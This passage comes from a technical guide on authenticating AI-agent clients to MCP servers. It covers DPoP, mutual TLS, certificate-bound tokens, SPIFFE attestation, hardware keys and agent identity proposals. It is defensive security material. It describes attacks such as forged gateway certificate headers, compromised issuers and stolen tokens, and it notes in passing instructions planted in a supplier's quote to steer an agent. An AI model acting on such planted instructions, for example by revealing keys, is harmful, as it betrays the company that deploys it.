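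EPOP's envelope should also fail more safely at servers that don't support it. A server that ignores DPoP may accept the token without checking the proof, but with EPOP there would be no ordinary token to accept. However, the client, authorization server and MCP server would all need new software at the same time. EPOP is one eBay engineer's proposal and is still changing. The May version put the short-lived authorization code in the envelope, and the July version sends it separately. DPoP is a finished standard that has been in use for several years, so it is the more practical choice for MCP now.

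### DPoP in MCP

The core Model Context Protocol specification doesn't yet provide for proving possession of a private key. Its July revision requires clients to send `Authorization: Bearer`, and its list of supporting standards omits DPoP. A DPoP client has to send `Authorization: DPoP` instead, and a server that enforces DPoP must reject a DPoP token sent as `Bearer`, so a client can't follow both rules in the same request.

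SEP-1932, a proposal to add DPoP to MCP, was already under review in March 2026, but that month's MCP roadmap left it outside the maintainers' priorities, to be reviewed as time permitted. A new roadmap in August made finalizing DPoP and promoting its adoption a priority. By 16 November, according to the updated roadmap, the specification was still unfinished and the working group responsible for it was still forming. SEP-1932 is also absent from the MCP index of accepted and final proposals, which has entries up to October.

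The next revision of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, and its review period ends in mid-January. That leaves little time for a proposal without an established working group. The maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking rather than a commitment.

DPoP could also be added to MCP as an extension. The Model Context Protocol documentation lists two official authorization extensions, one for client credentials and one for centrally managed company logins, but none for DPoP. *MCP Extensions* requires a working implementation in an official SDK before the maintainers review a proposed extension. To become stable, an extension normally needs independent client and server implementations that work together. All extensions are off by default, so developers would still have to turn it on.

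Developers who control both ends can use DPoP today with added software. *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider* (damienbod, 2025) describes a .NET server that requires a valid DPoP token for every MCP request. The official .NET SDK handles MCP, and a separate package from Duende checks the proofs. For TypeScript, Frontegg offers an add-on that replaces the SDK's standard HTTP component and attaches a proof to each request. These setups work only if the client, the authorization server and the MCP server all support DPoP. That requirement is hard to meet for a general-purpose client, which may deal with a dozen authorization servers, as Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes.

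DPoP can also be used in a more limited way, without changing the MCP server. Fett and colleagues allow an authorization server to issue a bearer access token while tying a desktop client's refresh token to the client's key. The invoice server then receives the `Bearer` header that MCP requires, and only the client and the authorization server need to support DPoP. A thief who copies both tokens without the key can use the access token until it expires but can't renew it. Unlike refresh-token rotation, this protection works even while the real client is idle.

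## Certificates and who vouches for a client's name

A valid signature shows that today's caller has the same key as yesterday's, but not whose key it is. The invoicing company could keep its own list of customers' public keys, which works for five customers but not for thousands whose agents keep replacing their keys. Instead, an issuer, also known as a certificate authority (CA), can check who holds a key and sign a statement about it, called a *certificate*. The invoice server then needs only the issuer's public key in advance.

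### What a certificate contains

Nearly all certificates follow a format called X.509. In readable form, the purchasing agent's certificate might look like this:

```
Serial number:           4f:1c:92:...
Issuer:                  Manufacturer Agents CA
Valid from:              2026-12-01 10:00 UTC
Valid until:             2026-12-02 10:00 UTC
Subject:                 Purchasing agent
Alternative name:        DNS:purchasing.manufacturer.example
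Public key:              P-256, 04:8a:...
May issue certificates:  no
Permitted use:           TLS client authentication
Issuer's signature:      30:45:02:...
```

The signature covers all the other fields, so changing the name or a date makes it invalid. Software normally compares the alternative name rather than the subject, because the subject can be free text.

Issuers usually keep their most valuable key, the *root* key, offline. They use it to certify an *intermediate* issuer, which signs the clients' certificates. The invoice server keeps the root certificate in its *trust store* and checks the chain from there:

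Verify(root key, intermediate certificate, *s*₁)
Verify(intermediate key, client certificate, *s*₂)

It also checks the dates, the permitted use and whether the intermediate may issue certificates. Without that last check, anyone with an ordinary certificate could use it to sign others for any name.

If every check passes, a trusted issuer has linked this name to this key. The caller could still be someone who merely copied the certificate, which isn't secret.

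### Mutual TLS, message by message

In ordinary HTTPS, only the server authenticates with a certificate. In *mutual TLS*, the client does too. With TLS 1.3, the current version, the purchasing agent connects to the invoice server like this:

1. The client sends `ClientHello`, with a random number and a temporary public key for this connection.
2. The server replies with `ServerHello`, which has its own random number and temporary key. Both sides can now compute a shared secret, and they encrypt everything that follows.
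3. The server sends `CertificateRequest`, which can list the issuers it accepts.
4. The server sends its `Certificate`, a signature called `CertificateVerify`, and `Finished`, a check value over the messages so far. The client verifies all of them.
5. The client sends its own `Certificate`. It has proved nothing yet.
6. The client sends its own `CertificateVerify`. **This is where it proves possession of its private key.**
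7. The client sends `Finished`. Once the server has checked it, the connection is ready for calls such as `approve_invoice`.

In step 6, the client signs a hash of the whole exchange:

*s* = Sign(client's private key, label ‖ Hash(`ClientHello` … client's `Certificate`))

The label is fixed text that marks the signature as a TLS 1.3 client's. The hash covers the server's random number and certificate, so the signature is not valid on any other connection, even if a malicious server relays it.

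A client with no suitable certificate can send an empty `Certificate` message and skip step 6. If the invoice server requests a certificate but doesn't require one, the connection still succeeds, and the application itself must refuse the caller.

Mutual TLS protects the full request in transit, including the invoice number, which a DPoP proof doesn't cover. But both sides hold the keys that protect the traffic, so the invoicing company gets no signed request to show an auditor later.

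### Certificate-bound tokens

The certificate identifies the client, while the access token shows what the manager approved. Unless the server links the two, an attacker with their own valid certificate could present a stolen token.

RFC 8705, an OAuth standard from 2020, provides the link. The client requests its token over mutual TLS, and the authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate in the token:

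```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com/mcp",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "kX4vR0esc3AC..." }
}
```

The invoice server hashes the certificate from the current connection with SHA-256 and compares the result with this value. A thief who has the token but not the private key can't complete step 6 with the right certificate.

The client still sends `Authorization: Bearer`, so unlike a DPoP client, it can follow MCP's header rule. But the hash covers the whole certificate, including its dates, so when the agent renews its certificate, its old token stops working even if the key is the same. The agent then has to get a new token, usually with its refresh token.

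This binding works even with a self-signed certificate, because the server only needs to recognize the same certificate again. On its own, the binding proves no more about the caller's name than DPoP does.

OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes a looser arrangement for the company's API. An organization can require an accepted client certificate on every request, in addition to an API key or other bearer credential. An outsider who finds a leaked API key then can't use it without a certificate and its private key. Going by that description, any accepted certificate works with any of the organization's API keys, so this would not stop one internal program from using another program's key.

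### When a gateway ends the connection

Many companies end the TLS connection at a gateway or load balancer. The MCP server behind it takes no part in the handshake, so it can't verify the client's signature. The gateway has to pass the client's identity on, for example in the `Client-Cert` header that the IETF's RFC 9440 defined in 2023:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: invoices.example.com
Client-Cert: :MIIBqDCCAU6gAwIB...:
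Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
```

The header contains the certificate but no proof that the caller has the private key. An attacker who has copied the purchasing agent's certificate, perhaps from a log, can forge the same header. They can send it through a gateway that fails to remove it, or connect directly to the MCP server from another machine on the internal network. A stolen certificate-bound token works here too, because the server checks the certificate hash in the token against the certificate in the forged header.

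The gateway must therefore delete any such header that arrives from outside and write its own. It also has to catch variant spellings, since some server software treats underscores and hyphens as the same. The MCP server should accept connections only from the gateway, preferably over a second mutual TLS connection. It should read the header on every request, because a gateway may send many clients' requests over one connection.

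Even then, an intruder who controls the gateway can pose as any client. The gateway could instead forward the connection without decrypting it, but then it couldn't inspect the calls. DPoP avoids part of the problem, because the MCP server can verify the client's proof directly.

### Who may name an agent

Vouching for a client's name is simple inside one company. The manufacturer runs a *private issuer*, which can identify the company's agents and gives them names that make sense within the company. The manufacturer installs the root certificate on its own servers and can replace all the certificates if something goes wrong.

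The invoicing company has a harder decision, which is whose statements about other companies to accept. It could install the manufacturer's root certificate but trust it only for names under the manufacturer's own domain. Without that limit, the manufacturer's issuer could certify an agent in a competitor's name, and the invoice server would accept the certificate. X.509 has a field for such limits, called *name constraints*, and the server can also keep its own list of the names each issuer may certify.

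Separate agreements of this kind are manageable with a dozen large customers. If 50 companies all deal with one another, they need 1,225 agreements. With one shared issuer, they need only 50, but a failure at that issuer affects every company.

An attacker who deceives or breaks into a trusted issuer can impersonate the purchasing agent without its key. They generate their own key, get a certificate for it in the agent's name and pass every step of mutual TLS. The real agent keeps working, so its owner may notice nothing. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used to spy on users in Iran. Certificate-bound tokens limit the damage a little, because the attacker can't use the agent's existing tokens with the false certificate. But the attacker can request new tokens if the authorization server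 identifies clients by certificate name alone.

A certificate can also mislead even when its issuer follows the rules, because the most common kind proves only that its holder controls a domain. Similar-looking domains are therefore as much a problem here as with client metadata documents. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier and can't tell the supplier's agent from an impostor with a similar-looking domain.

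### Public issuers stop certifying clients

Almost every computer trusts the public certificate authorities, and many of their website certificates have also permitted client authentication, which made them seem a ready-made way to vouch for clients. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) is ending this dual use. From 15 March 2027, new certificates under the roots that Chrome trusts may permit only server authentication. New intermediate issuers under those roots have had to meet the same rule since 15 June 2026. Private issuers are unaffected, and public ones may still certify clients under separate roots.

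Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, stopped earlier. Its *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) gives 8 July 2026 as the last day for client certificates. They lasted at most 90 days, so all of them have now expired. DigiCert (2025), a large commercial issuer, planned to stop on 1 March 2026 but now gives the date as 1 March 2027.

The change won't affect most MCP clients, because the protocol doesn't require them to have a certificate. It does affect developers who wanted to use their website's certificate to identify an agent to other companies. They now need either a private issuer, whose root every server has to install, or a public issuer with a separate root for clients. DigiCert's X9 PKI is an example of the second option and follows rules from a standards body for the financial industry. Salesforce's *Action Required* announces that Salesforce will begin trusting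 specific roots that still issue client certificates.

Let's Encrypt argues that a private issuer is better for many uses of client certificates. This is reasonable, since a server that accepted any public certificate without checking the name would admit everyone with a domain. But domain names are the only names that nearly all companies already share, and no other issuer of client certificates is as widely trusted. Some developers of mail and chat servers have responded by accepting server-only certificates from clients, which keeps the familiar names but uses the certificates for a purpose the issuer did not approve.

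A large vendor can do without public certificate issuers. OpenAI's *Authentication* explains that ChatGPT presents a client certificate managed by OpenAI when it connects to MCP servers. A server can check this certificate by verifying that it chains to OpenAI's published intermediate issuer, permits client authentication and has the name `mtls.prod.connectors.openai.com`. The server should not require one particular certificate, because OpenAI may replace it.

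This check catches a program that falsely claims to be ChatGPT, but it doesn't distinguish one ChatGPT user from another, so an attacker with an ordinary account would pass. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep using OAuth to authenticate the user. The check also depends on OpenAI running the client on its own machines, where it can protect the key. The vendor of a desktop product would have to give every installation its own key and certificate. Each vendor that copies OpenAI's approach adds another root certificate and another naming rule for servers to maintain.

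Ordinary website certificates can still help verify a client's identity indirectly. For example, ChatGPT can sign its token requests with `private_key_jwt`. The authorization server fetches the public keys from ChatGPT's website over HTTPS, so the website's server certificate links the keys to OpenAI's domain. Chrome's rule doesn't affect this method, but the method identifies the client only to the authorization server.

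### Revocation and short lifetimes

When a client's private key leaks, the client's certificate remains valid until it expires or the issuer revokes it. The issuer can regularly publish a *revocation list*, which is a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Servers download the list in advance, so their copy may be out of date. With an *online check*, the server asks the issuer whether a particular certificate has been revoked, or the client attaches a recent signed answer from the issuer.

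If the server accepts a certificate when the issuer doesn't reply to an online check, an attacker can defeat the check by blocking the query. But refusing the certificate locks out honest clients during an outage at the issuer.

The alternative is to issue certificates that expire within hours and skip revocation.

| Method | When a stolen key stops working | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List that servers download daily | Up to 24 hours after the issuer lists the certificate | Someone must notice the theft |
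| Online check, with answers reused for an hour | Up to an hour after revocation | Someone must notice the theft, and the issuer must be reachable |
| One-hour certificate without revocation | Up to an hour after the theft | Clients depend on constant renewal |

Noticing a theft is usually the slowest part of responding to it, as it was in the Drift case. Faster revocation lists or online checks don't help until someone notices the theft, but a certificate that expires after an hour limits the damage even if nobody does. As with short-lived tokens, this protection fails if the thief can also renew the certificate.

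Short lifetimes also need reliable automation. If 10,000 instances of an agent each renew every half hour, the issuer must sign 480,000 certificates a day. An outage longer than half an hour begins to lock agents out. SPIFFE, a set of standards for identifying running programs, supports automated issuance. By comparison, the short-lived website certificates that Let's Encrypt made generally available in January 2026 last 160 hours, according to webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (2026). A stolen key for one of these would remain useful for 80 hours on average.

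TLS normally checks a certificate only when a connection opens, however short the certificate's lifetime. A connection that opens at 10:59 can outlast a certificate that expires at 11:00 unless the server closes the connection or checks the certificate again.

### Passports, registries and agent names

Three proposals would build an identity system specifically for agents. The Agent Name Service (ANS) (Courtney and colleagues) gives each agent a name based on an internet domain. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signed "agent passports" and signed messages for MCP. *SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central registry of everything that takes part in a call.

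| Proposal | Who issues identities | What gets a signature | Deployment and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | A registration authority checks who controls the domain, and a private issuer signs the client certificate | Certificates and the log of registrations | GoDaddy runs a production service. The draft sets performance targets but reports no measurements. |
| MCPS | Any organization can run a "Trust Authority" | Passports, messages and tool definitions | Reference code with 128 tests, but no reported deployment |
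| SMCP | Registry and credential services, whose operators the paper leaves open | Credentials, login challenges, tool results and audit records | A design and worked example, with no implementation |

Under **ANS**, the manufacturer first proves that it controls its domain, for instance by publishing a value that the registration authority has chosen. The agent then gets an ordinary server certificate for its address from a public issuer, and an *identity certificate* for a name such as `ans://v3.1.0.purchasing.manufacturer.example` from a private issuer. It presents the identity certificate when it calls another agent over mutual TLS. Public issuers' rules already prohibited names of this form, so ANS doesn't depend on the client certificates that those issuers are withdrawing. But the invoice server has to install the private issuer's root certificate.

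Each registration also goes into an append-only log. The log gives the domain's owner a chance to find a false registration, though it can't prevent one. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte. But the same company may run both the registration authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues concede that their guarantees fail if the two operators collude. Their main remedy is to publish the log's fingerprint on an independent ledger.

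The version number in the name doesn't prove which software an agent is running. Every change to the software is supposed to bring a new version and certificate, but the registration authority doesn't inspect the running program, so a vendor can change the model without reporting it and keep the old certificate. The 2026 draft also allows old versions to remain active alongside new ones. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a stricter design, which revokes the old identity certificate as soon as the version changes.

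GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* lists MCP among the supported protocols. Agents can obtain ANS names from a working registry, but the names help prevent impersonation only where MCP servers check them.

**MCPS.** The client signs a hash of each whole MCP message, including the tool's name and arguments. An attacker who copies a signed `tools/list` request therefore can't turn it into a call to `approve_invoice`, as they could with a DPoP proof. Servers choose how much evidence to require:

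| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| L0 | No verification, or a passport that the agent signed itself |
| L1 | Signed messages and a passport from any Trust Authority |
| L2 | The authority's root key is in the server's trust store |
| L3 | The authority has also verified control of the address in the passport, and tool definitions have valid signatures |
| L4 | Both sides authenticate, the authority has audited the agent's security, and the server checks for revocation in real time |

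L1 means little, since an attacker can run a Trust Authority. Under the draft's verification steps, a passport from an unknown authority counts as L0.

Clients have a more serious problem at the higher levels. A passport contains an address, called its *origin*, and a server must reject any client whose passport has an origin different from the server's own address. The purchasing agent therefore needs a separate passport for every server it calls. For L3 and L4, the authority must also verify that the passport's holder controls that address. The manufacturer doesn't control the invoicing company's address, so its agent could never get an L3 passport for the invoice server if the rule is read literally. The rule makes sense for servers, but clients need a separate field for their own domain.

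Sharif dates the draft August 2026, but it still places the passport exchange in the opening handshake, which MCP removed in July. The draft also has no equivalent of the X.509 field that allows a certificate's holder to issue other certificates, so only a difference in layout distinguishes an intermediate authority's passport from an ordinary agent's.

SMCP would give every user, agent, MCP server and model a 32-character identity code, and its registry would record details such as a hash of an agent's code or model. A caller would prove its identity by signing a fresh challenge. Its request would also list the chain of people and agents behind the call, which would help the invoice server if it could trust whoever supplied the chain. Hou and colleagues support the design by matching known threats to its controls, but it is still untested. They plan reference implementations in the near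 term and leave federation across many domains to the long term. Until then, two companies have to agree on a registry before they can use SMCP to learn anything about each other's agents.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) suggests that platform vendors such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains could each run an issuer and sign the others' certificates, though its proposal certifies MCP servers and not clients. In the prototype, checking a certificate took a median of 4.2 milliseconds the first time and 0.3 milliseconds once the result was stored, so speed is not an obstacle. The security tests involved malicious servers and injected instructions, so they don't show how well the scheme would stop false clients.

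The same arrangement could verify that a client is a genuine copy of a vendor's product. But the vendor of the purchasing product doesn't know which agents the manufacturer has authorized to pay invoices. Only the manufacturer can vouch for that, so the invoice server would still need a way to recognize the manufacturer's own issuer.

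## Attestation of the program that holds the key

Before signing a certificate for the purchasing agent, an issuer must verify that the public key comes from that agent. If the manufacturer gives the agent a password to send with its request, someone has to deliver the password, and anyone who can read the file that holds it can get a certificate in the agent's name. Encrypting the file doesn't solve this, because the decryption key also has to be delivered and protected. The *first-credential problem* is that something must show that a client is entitled to a trusted key before the client has one.

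A program can't prove its identity by describing itself, because an impostor can send the same description. The evidence has to come from something that can inspect the program from outside, such as the operating system or the cloud platform that started it. *Attestation* is signed evidence of this kind about which program or machine holds a key.

### How SPIRE identifies a program

SPIFFE gives each running program a name, the *SPIFFE ID*. The purchasing agent's might be:

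```
spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent
```

The part after the two slashes is the *trust domain*, which covers all programs whose identities depend on the same root of trust. The manufacturer chooses the rest of the name. Like a client ID, the name is public. To prove that the name is its own, the program presents a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), a short-lived signed document that contains the name.

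SPIRE is open-source software that decides which program gets which document. It has a central server and a helper program on every machine. An administrator registers the purchasing agent in advance:

```
SPIFFE ID:   spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent
Machine:     spiffe://manufacturer.example/machines/procurement-1
Properties:  unix:user:purchasing
             unix:path:/opt/purchasing/agent
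             unix:sha256:9f2c61...
```

The agent then gets its first credential like this:

1. The helper starts on the machine and proves which machine it is on. In a cloud, it can send the SPIRE server a statement about the virtual machine that the cloud provider has signed. The server checks the signature and gives the helper its own identity.
2. The purchasing agent connects to the helper through a local socket. It sends no password.
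3. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, and looks up the process's user account, file path and file hash.
4. If all the registered properties match, the helper gives the process an SVID and the private key that belongs to it. It supplies a new pair before the old one expires.

An attacker who copies the agent's files to a laptop gets no identity, because the laptop can't pass step 1. Another program on the right machine fails step 4.

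How much attestation proves depends on what the administrator registered. The file hash changes with every update, so an administrator may leave it out, and then any program run from the registered path under the registered account gets the identity. Many agents are Python scripts, so the running program is the Python interpreter, whose path and hash are the same whatever script it runs. Packaging the agent as a container image and registering the image's hash avoids this problem.

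SPIRE also relies on information from the operating system. An intruder with full control of a machine can get any identity registered for that machine, but not identities registered only for other machines. An intruder who can edit the registrations can give their own program any name in the trust domain.

### An identity document instead of a client secret

An agent with an SVID doesn't need a separate secret for the authorization server. Schwenkschuster, Kasselmann and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication*, describe how it can log in with the SVID instead. Leaving out the web encoding, a request might be:

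```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com

grant_type=client_credentials
&client_id=https://manufacturer.example/client.json
&client_assertion_type=
  urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-spiffe
&client_assertion=eyJhbGciOi...
```

The last field holds the SVID, here a JWT. The authorization server checks that the SVID has not expired, that it names this server as its only audience and that its signature matches the trust domain's keys. It also compares the SPIFFE ID with the client's metadata document:

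```json
{
  "client_id": "https://manufacturer.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "PurchasingAgent",
  "spiffe_id": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/*",
  "spiffe_bundle_endpoint": "https://manufacturer.example/bundle.json"
}
```

The last address supplies the trust domain's public keys. The asterisk matches every SPIFFE ID that begins with `spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/`. This is convenient for a company with hundreds of purchasing agents, but it also lets in an experimental agent that a developer has registered as `purchasing/test`.

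SVIDs come in three forms, and they don't protect equally well against theft:

| Form | How the client uses it | What a thief needs | Lifetime in the draft's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWT-SVID | Sends it with the token request | The document alone | 5 minutes |
| X.509-SVID | Connects over mutual TLS | The private key | 1 hour |
| WIT-SVID, based on a WIMSE identity token | Sends it with a freshly signed proof | The private key | 1 hour |

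As with `private_key_jwt`, all three forms protect the login, not the calls that follow.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues also require the authorization server to trust the SPIFFE trust domain beforehand, which the two parties must arrange themselves. The manufacturer can easily arrange this trust for its own servers, but the invoicing company has to make the same decision as with a private certificate issuer. If it accepts the manufacturer's trust domain, it learns that the manufacturer's SPIRE server issued the purchasing agent's credential, but not whether the agent's registration included a file hash or only an account name.

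### Desktop and mobile apps

The vendor of the purchasing product can't run SPIRE on every customer's laptop. For such clients, the IETF is working on a method in which the vendor vouches for each installed copy. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication*, set it out in these steps:

1. The installed copy generates a key pair and gathers evidence about itself, its operating system or its hardware.
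2. It sends the public key and the evidence to the *client attester*, normally a service that the vendor runs.
3. The attester checks the evidence, and checks that the copy has the private key. It then signs an attestation, which the copy keeps.
4. When the copy requests a token, it sends the attestation and a fresh signature made with its private key.

The attestation's main contents would be:

```json
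{
  "sub": "https://purchasing.example/client.json",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796205600,
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256",
                    "x": "VcKVNBZ4...", "y": "f-E-hYE3..." } }
}
```

Here `sub` is the client ID and `cnf` holds the copy's public key. The authorization server must already trust the attester's key. Because each copy has its own key, this solves the problem with `private_key_jwt` on desktops, where all copies would have to share one. The vendor also doesn't learn which authorization servers its customers use, because the copy presents the attestation itself.

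A copy can also send its attestation to the MCP server, if the server supports this. A client that uses DPoP can use one signature for both DPoP and the attestation. The draft's twelfth revision, from October 2026, has the working group's consensus and is waiting for its final write-up.

The attester decides how long an attestation stays valid, though servers may refuse attestations they consider too old. Looker and colleagues give a sample that lasts 24 years. It is only an illustration, but a laptop can become infected with malicious software in much less time.

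Attestation could stop a malicious program from impersonating a desktop client on localhost. The program could still receive the authorization code on port 3000, but to exchange the code for a token it would need an attestation for its own key, which a sound attester would refuse to issue. The authorization server would have to require attestation for that client ID, because otherwise the program could leave it out.

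The draft does not specify the evidence in step 1, and the result depends on it. The best evidence is available on phones, where Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity can help a vendor confirm that a request comes from a genuine copy of its app. But phone apps can usually receive the code through a link that the operating system reserves for them, so they seldom need localhost. On many desktops, a program has no comparable way to prove that it is genuine. If the vendor's attester accepts a customer's login as evidence, a malicious program that steals the login also gets an attestation.

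Attestation would therefore close the localhost gap only on desktops where the operating system or hardware can reliably identify the program. Elsewhere it would only make the attack harder. Even with a perfect check, an attacker could still steal a bearer token from the genuine product after the manager logs in.

Companies can also use device management to control which programs run on their employees' machines, but the OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) notes that it doesn't reach unmanaged desktops. At the event it describes, planned for a conference that starts on 7 December 2026, participants will test whether different vendors' MCP products work together. They can test client secrets, signed JWTs and mutual TLS, but the plan includes neither SPIFFE nor client attestation.

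### The agent identity management system

A proposal from March 2026 puts attestation into a broader scheme for AI agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call it the *agent identity management system*. It is a model of the necessary functions, not a product, and it reuses SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth. Each layer depends on the ones above it in this table:

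| Layer | For the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | One stable name, such as its SPIFFE ID |
| Credentials | A short-lived document that ties the name to a key |
| Attestation | Evidence of what the program is and where it runs |
| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal of the credentials |
| Authentication | Mutual TLS or signed requests |
| Authorization | An OAuth token that states what the agent may do, and for whom |
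| Monitoring and remediation | Logs, and withdrawal of access when something goes wrong |

Kasselman and colleagues compare attestation to the identity check a person goes through to open an account. The attestation evidence determines whether an agent gets a credential and what kind it gets. A higher-risk agent may need several independent pieces of evidence.

The model's weakness is that it accepts too wide a range of evidence, from signed hardware reports to "operator assertions", in which the company running the agent says what the agent is. One company could follow the model by using hardware checks, and another by having an administrator fill in a form.

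The July revision removed attestation as a separate layer and made the checks part of provisioning, under the name *posture assessment*. Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular mechanism or evidence format for it. They also added a rule that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials, so a planted instruction can't get the model to reveal a key.

By September, the IETF's WIMSE working group had adopted the proposal, and a successor draft had replaced it.

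### MCP's workload identity extension

*Workload identity federation* relies on a cloud platform's existing record of which program it started. The platform signs a short-lived token that names the program, and the program exchanges it for an access token at an authorization server that trusts the platform. The IETF's draft on workload identity practices (2026) presents this as the industry's replacement for stored passwords and API keys.

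MCP needs something similar because its authorization assumes a person with a browser. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, existing servers work around this with pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. A proposed extension, SEP-1933, would let a client log in with its platform's identity. A reviewer objected that developers of programs working on a request that a user started might think the extension wasn't for them, so an editor, PieterKas (2025), suggested wording that covers both these programs and fully autonomous ones.

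The maintainers made SEP-1933 and the DPoP proposal priorities in August 2026, and both are waiting for the same working group to form. The Model Context Protocol documentation does not list SEP-1933 among its official extensions. The maintainers are also discussing *human-presence attestation*, which would help a server tell a client with a person at the keyboard from an agent running alone.

One vendor, MintMCP, already offers federation for MCP. Its *Workload identity federation* explains that an agent requests a token from its own platform and sends it with every MCP request. MintMCP checks the token and matches it to an agent that the customer has registered. The customer no longer has to store a secret with the agent, but the platform's token is still a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it until it expires. The feature is available only on request, and the documentation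 gives no figures on its use.

If a cloud platform uses one issuer to sign tokens for all its customers, and the invoice server's authorization server checks only the issuer, another customer's program on the same cloud passes the check. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) would require platforms for AI agents to use a separate issuer for each customer.

### Identical copies

Suppose the manufacturer runs two copies of the purchasing agent from the same image. They have the same properties, so with the registration above, SPIRE gives both the same SPIFFE ID. Each copy can have its own key, but if it renews a one-hour certificate every half hour, it goes through 48 keys a day. A log of keys is then useful only if someone also records which copy had which key. Client attestation has a similar limit, since all copies of a product share one client ID.

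The manufacturer can give each copy its own name if SPIRE can observe a difference between them, such as separate user accounts. On a platform that hosts agents for customers, the obstacle is more often administrative. Carleton notes that whoever creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the services it will use. Companies therefore share one credential among all their agents. The draft proposes that the platform give every agent a permanent identifier and never reuse it.

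Giving each copy its own name helps an investigator, but it doesn't show that the copy should exist. An intruder who can start another copy of the approved program on an approved machine gets a valid identity for it. Attestation then correctly identifies the program as the purchasing agent, although nobody at the manufacturer asked for that copy.

### Sub-agents started at run time

The purchasing agent may start a sub-agent to compare shipping prices. If the sub-agent is another conversation with the model inside the same process, SPIRE detects only one process. The sub-agent works under its parent's identity and, unless the harness restricts it, can approve invoices too.

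A sub-agent that runs as a separate process can have its own identity, but SPIRE needs a registration that matches it, and nobody can write one by hand for every agent that exists for two minutes. Under Carleton's proposal, the customer's administrator approves the platform once. Authorization servers must then accept an agent they have never encountered if the platform has signed for it. They decide what the agent may do from attributes such as its group or role.

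This makes new agents easy to identify, but it requires complete trust in the platform. An intruder who can create agents on the platform gets valid identities for them. Removing an agent is slower than adding one, because the platform can only stop signing for it, and any grant or token already issued works until it expires. With a five-minute grant, as in the draft's example, and a one-hour access token, a retired agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes.

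The proposal is an early individual draft with many unfinished parts. It excludes run-time attestation and agents acting for users, so it doesn't solve the harder problem of giving a sub-agent part of its parent's authority. The Model Context Protocol maintainers also plan to work on that problem.

### A changed model or changed instructions

An attacker who replaces the purchasing agent's program file changes the file's hash. If the registration includes the original hash, the replacement gets no SVID. But much of what determines an agent's behavior is not in that file.

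The model usually runs on another company's machines, and the harness reaches it over the internet. If the provider replaces the model behind the same address, none of the properties that SPIRE checks change. A server can identify the model only by inferring it from behaviour or relying on what the provider reports.

Standing instructions are easier to cover. If the manufacturer puts them in the container image, an edit changes the image's hash and the agent gets no identity until an administrator approves the new version. This protects against tampering, but a team that edits its instructions daily may soon turn the check off. If the harness loads the instructions from a database when it starts, the hash doesn't cover them.

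No hash covers text that arrives while the program works, such as a planted instruction in the supplier's quote.

### Keys in hardware

A *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security chip found in most modern business computers, can create a key and sign with it without releasing it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend hardware key storage where it is available but don't require it. An attestation can also state that a client's key is in hardware, so a server could refuse clients that keep theirs in a file.

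A TPM can also help attest the machine. As the computer starts, each stage hashes the next one before running it, and the chip adds the hash to a register:

new value = SHA-256(old value ‖ hash of next component)

Software can't set the register directly. If one component differs, the final value also differs, and later components can't restore the expected value. The chip then signs the final value together with a fresh challenge from the verifier. The signed value can reveal a modified operating system, which matters because SPIRE relies on the operating system to identify programs. However, the measurements often stop at the operating system and don't include the purchasing agent itself.

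Neither use of the chip helps against malicious code inside the purchasing agent, which can simply ask the chip to sign.

### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's administrators. Several Intel and AMD server processors offer one. The processor hashes the software it loads into the environment and can sign a report such as:

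report = Sign(processor's key, hash of software ‖ hash of client's public key ‖ challenge)

Attestation is a strong answer to the first-credential problem. The software generates its key inside the environment, and the attestation report ties the key to that exact software. An issuer can check the processor maker's signature on the report, compare the software's hash with an approved one and sign a certificate, without first sending a password. An administrator who controls the machine can stop the purchasing agent but shouldn't be able to read its key.

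The issuer still has to know which hash is right, so if the purchasing product's vendor releases an update every week, someone has to approve a new hash every week. The report also proves only that the approved software started, so an attacker who later exploits a bug in that software can use the key even though the report is valid. The isolation has also failed at times. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys by tapping the connection to the memory. An attacker with such keys could forge reports.

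The protected environment normally contains an AI agent's harness but not its model. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model could load the model into a protected environment too, and include its weights and standing instructions in the measurement. The invoicing company could then verify far more about the caller than it could from an ordinary MCP request.

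## Reputation among agents

Attestation can show the invoice server which program is calling, but not whether that program has dealt honestly with others. *Reputation* is a prediction of how a party will behave, based on reports of its past conduct and attached to an identifier such as a domain name or public key. Authentication has to come first, because an impostor that can use the purchasing agent's name benefits from its good record as much as the agent does.

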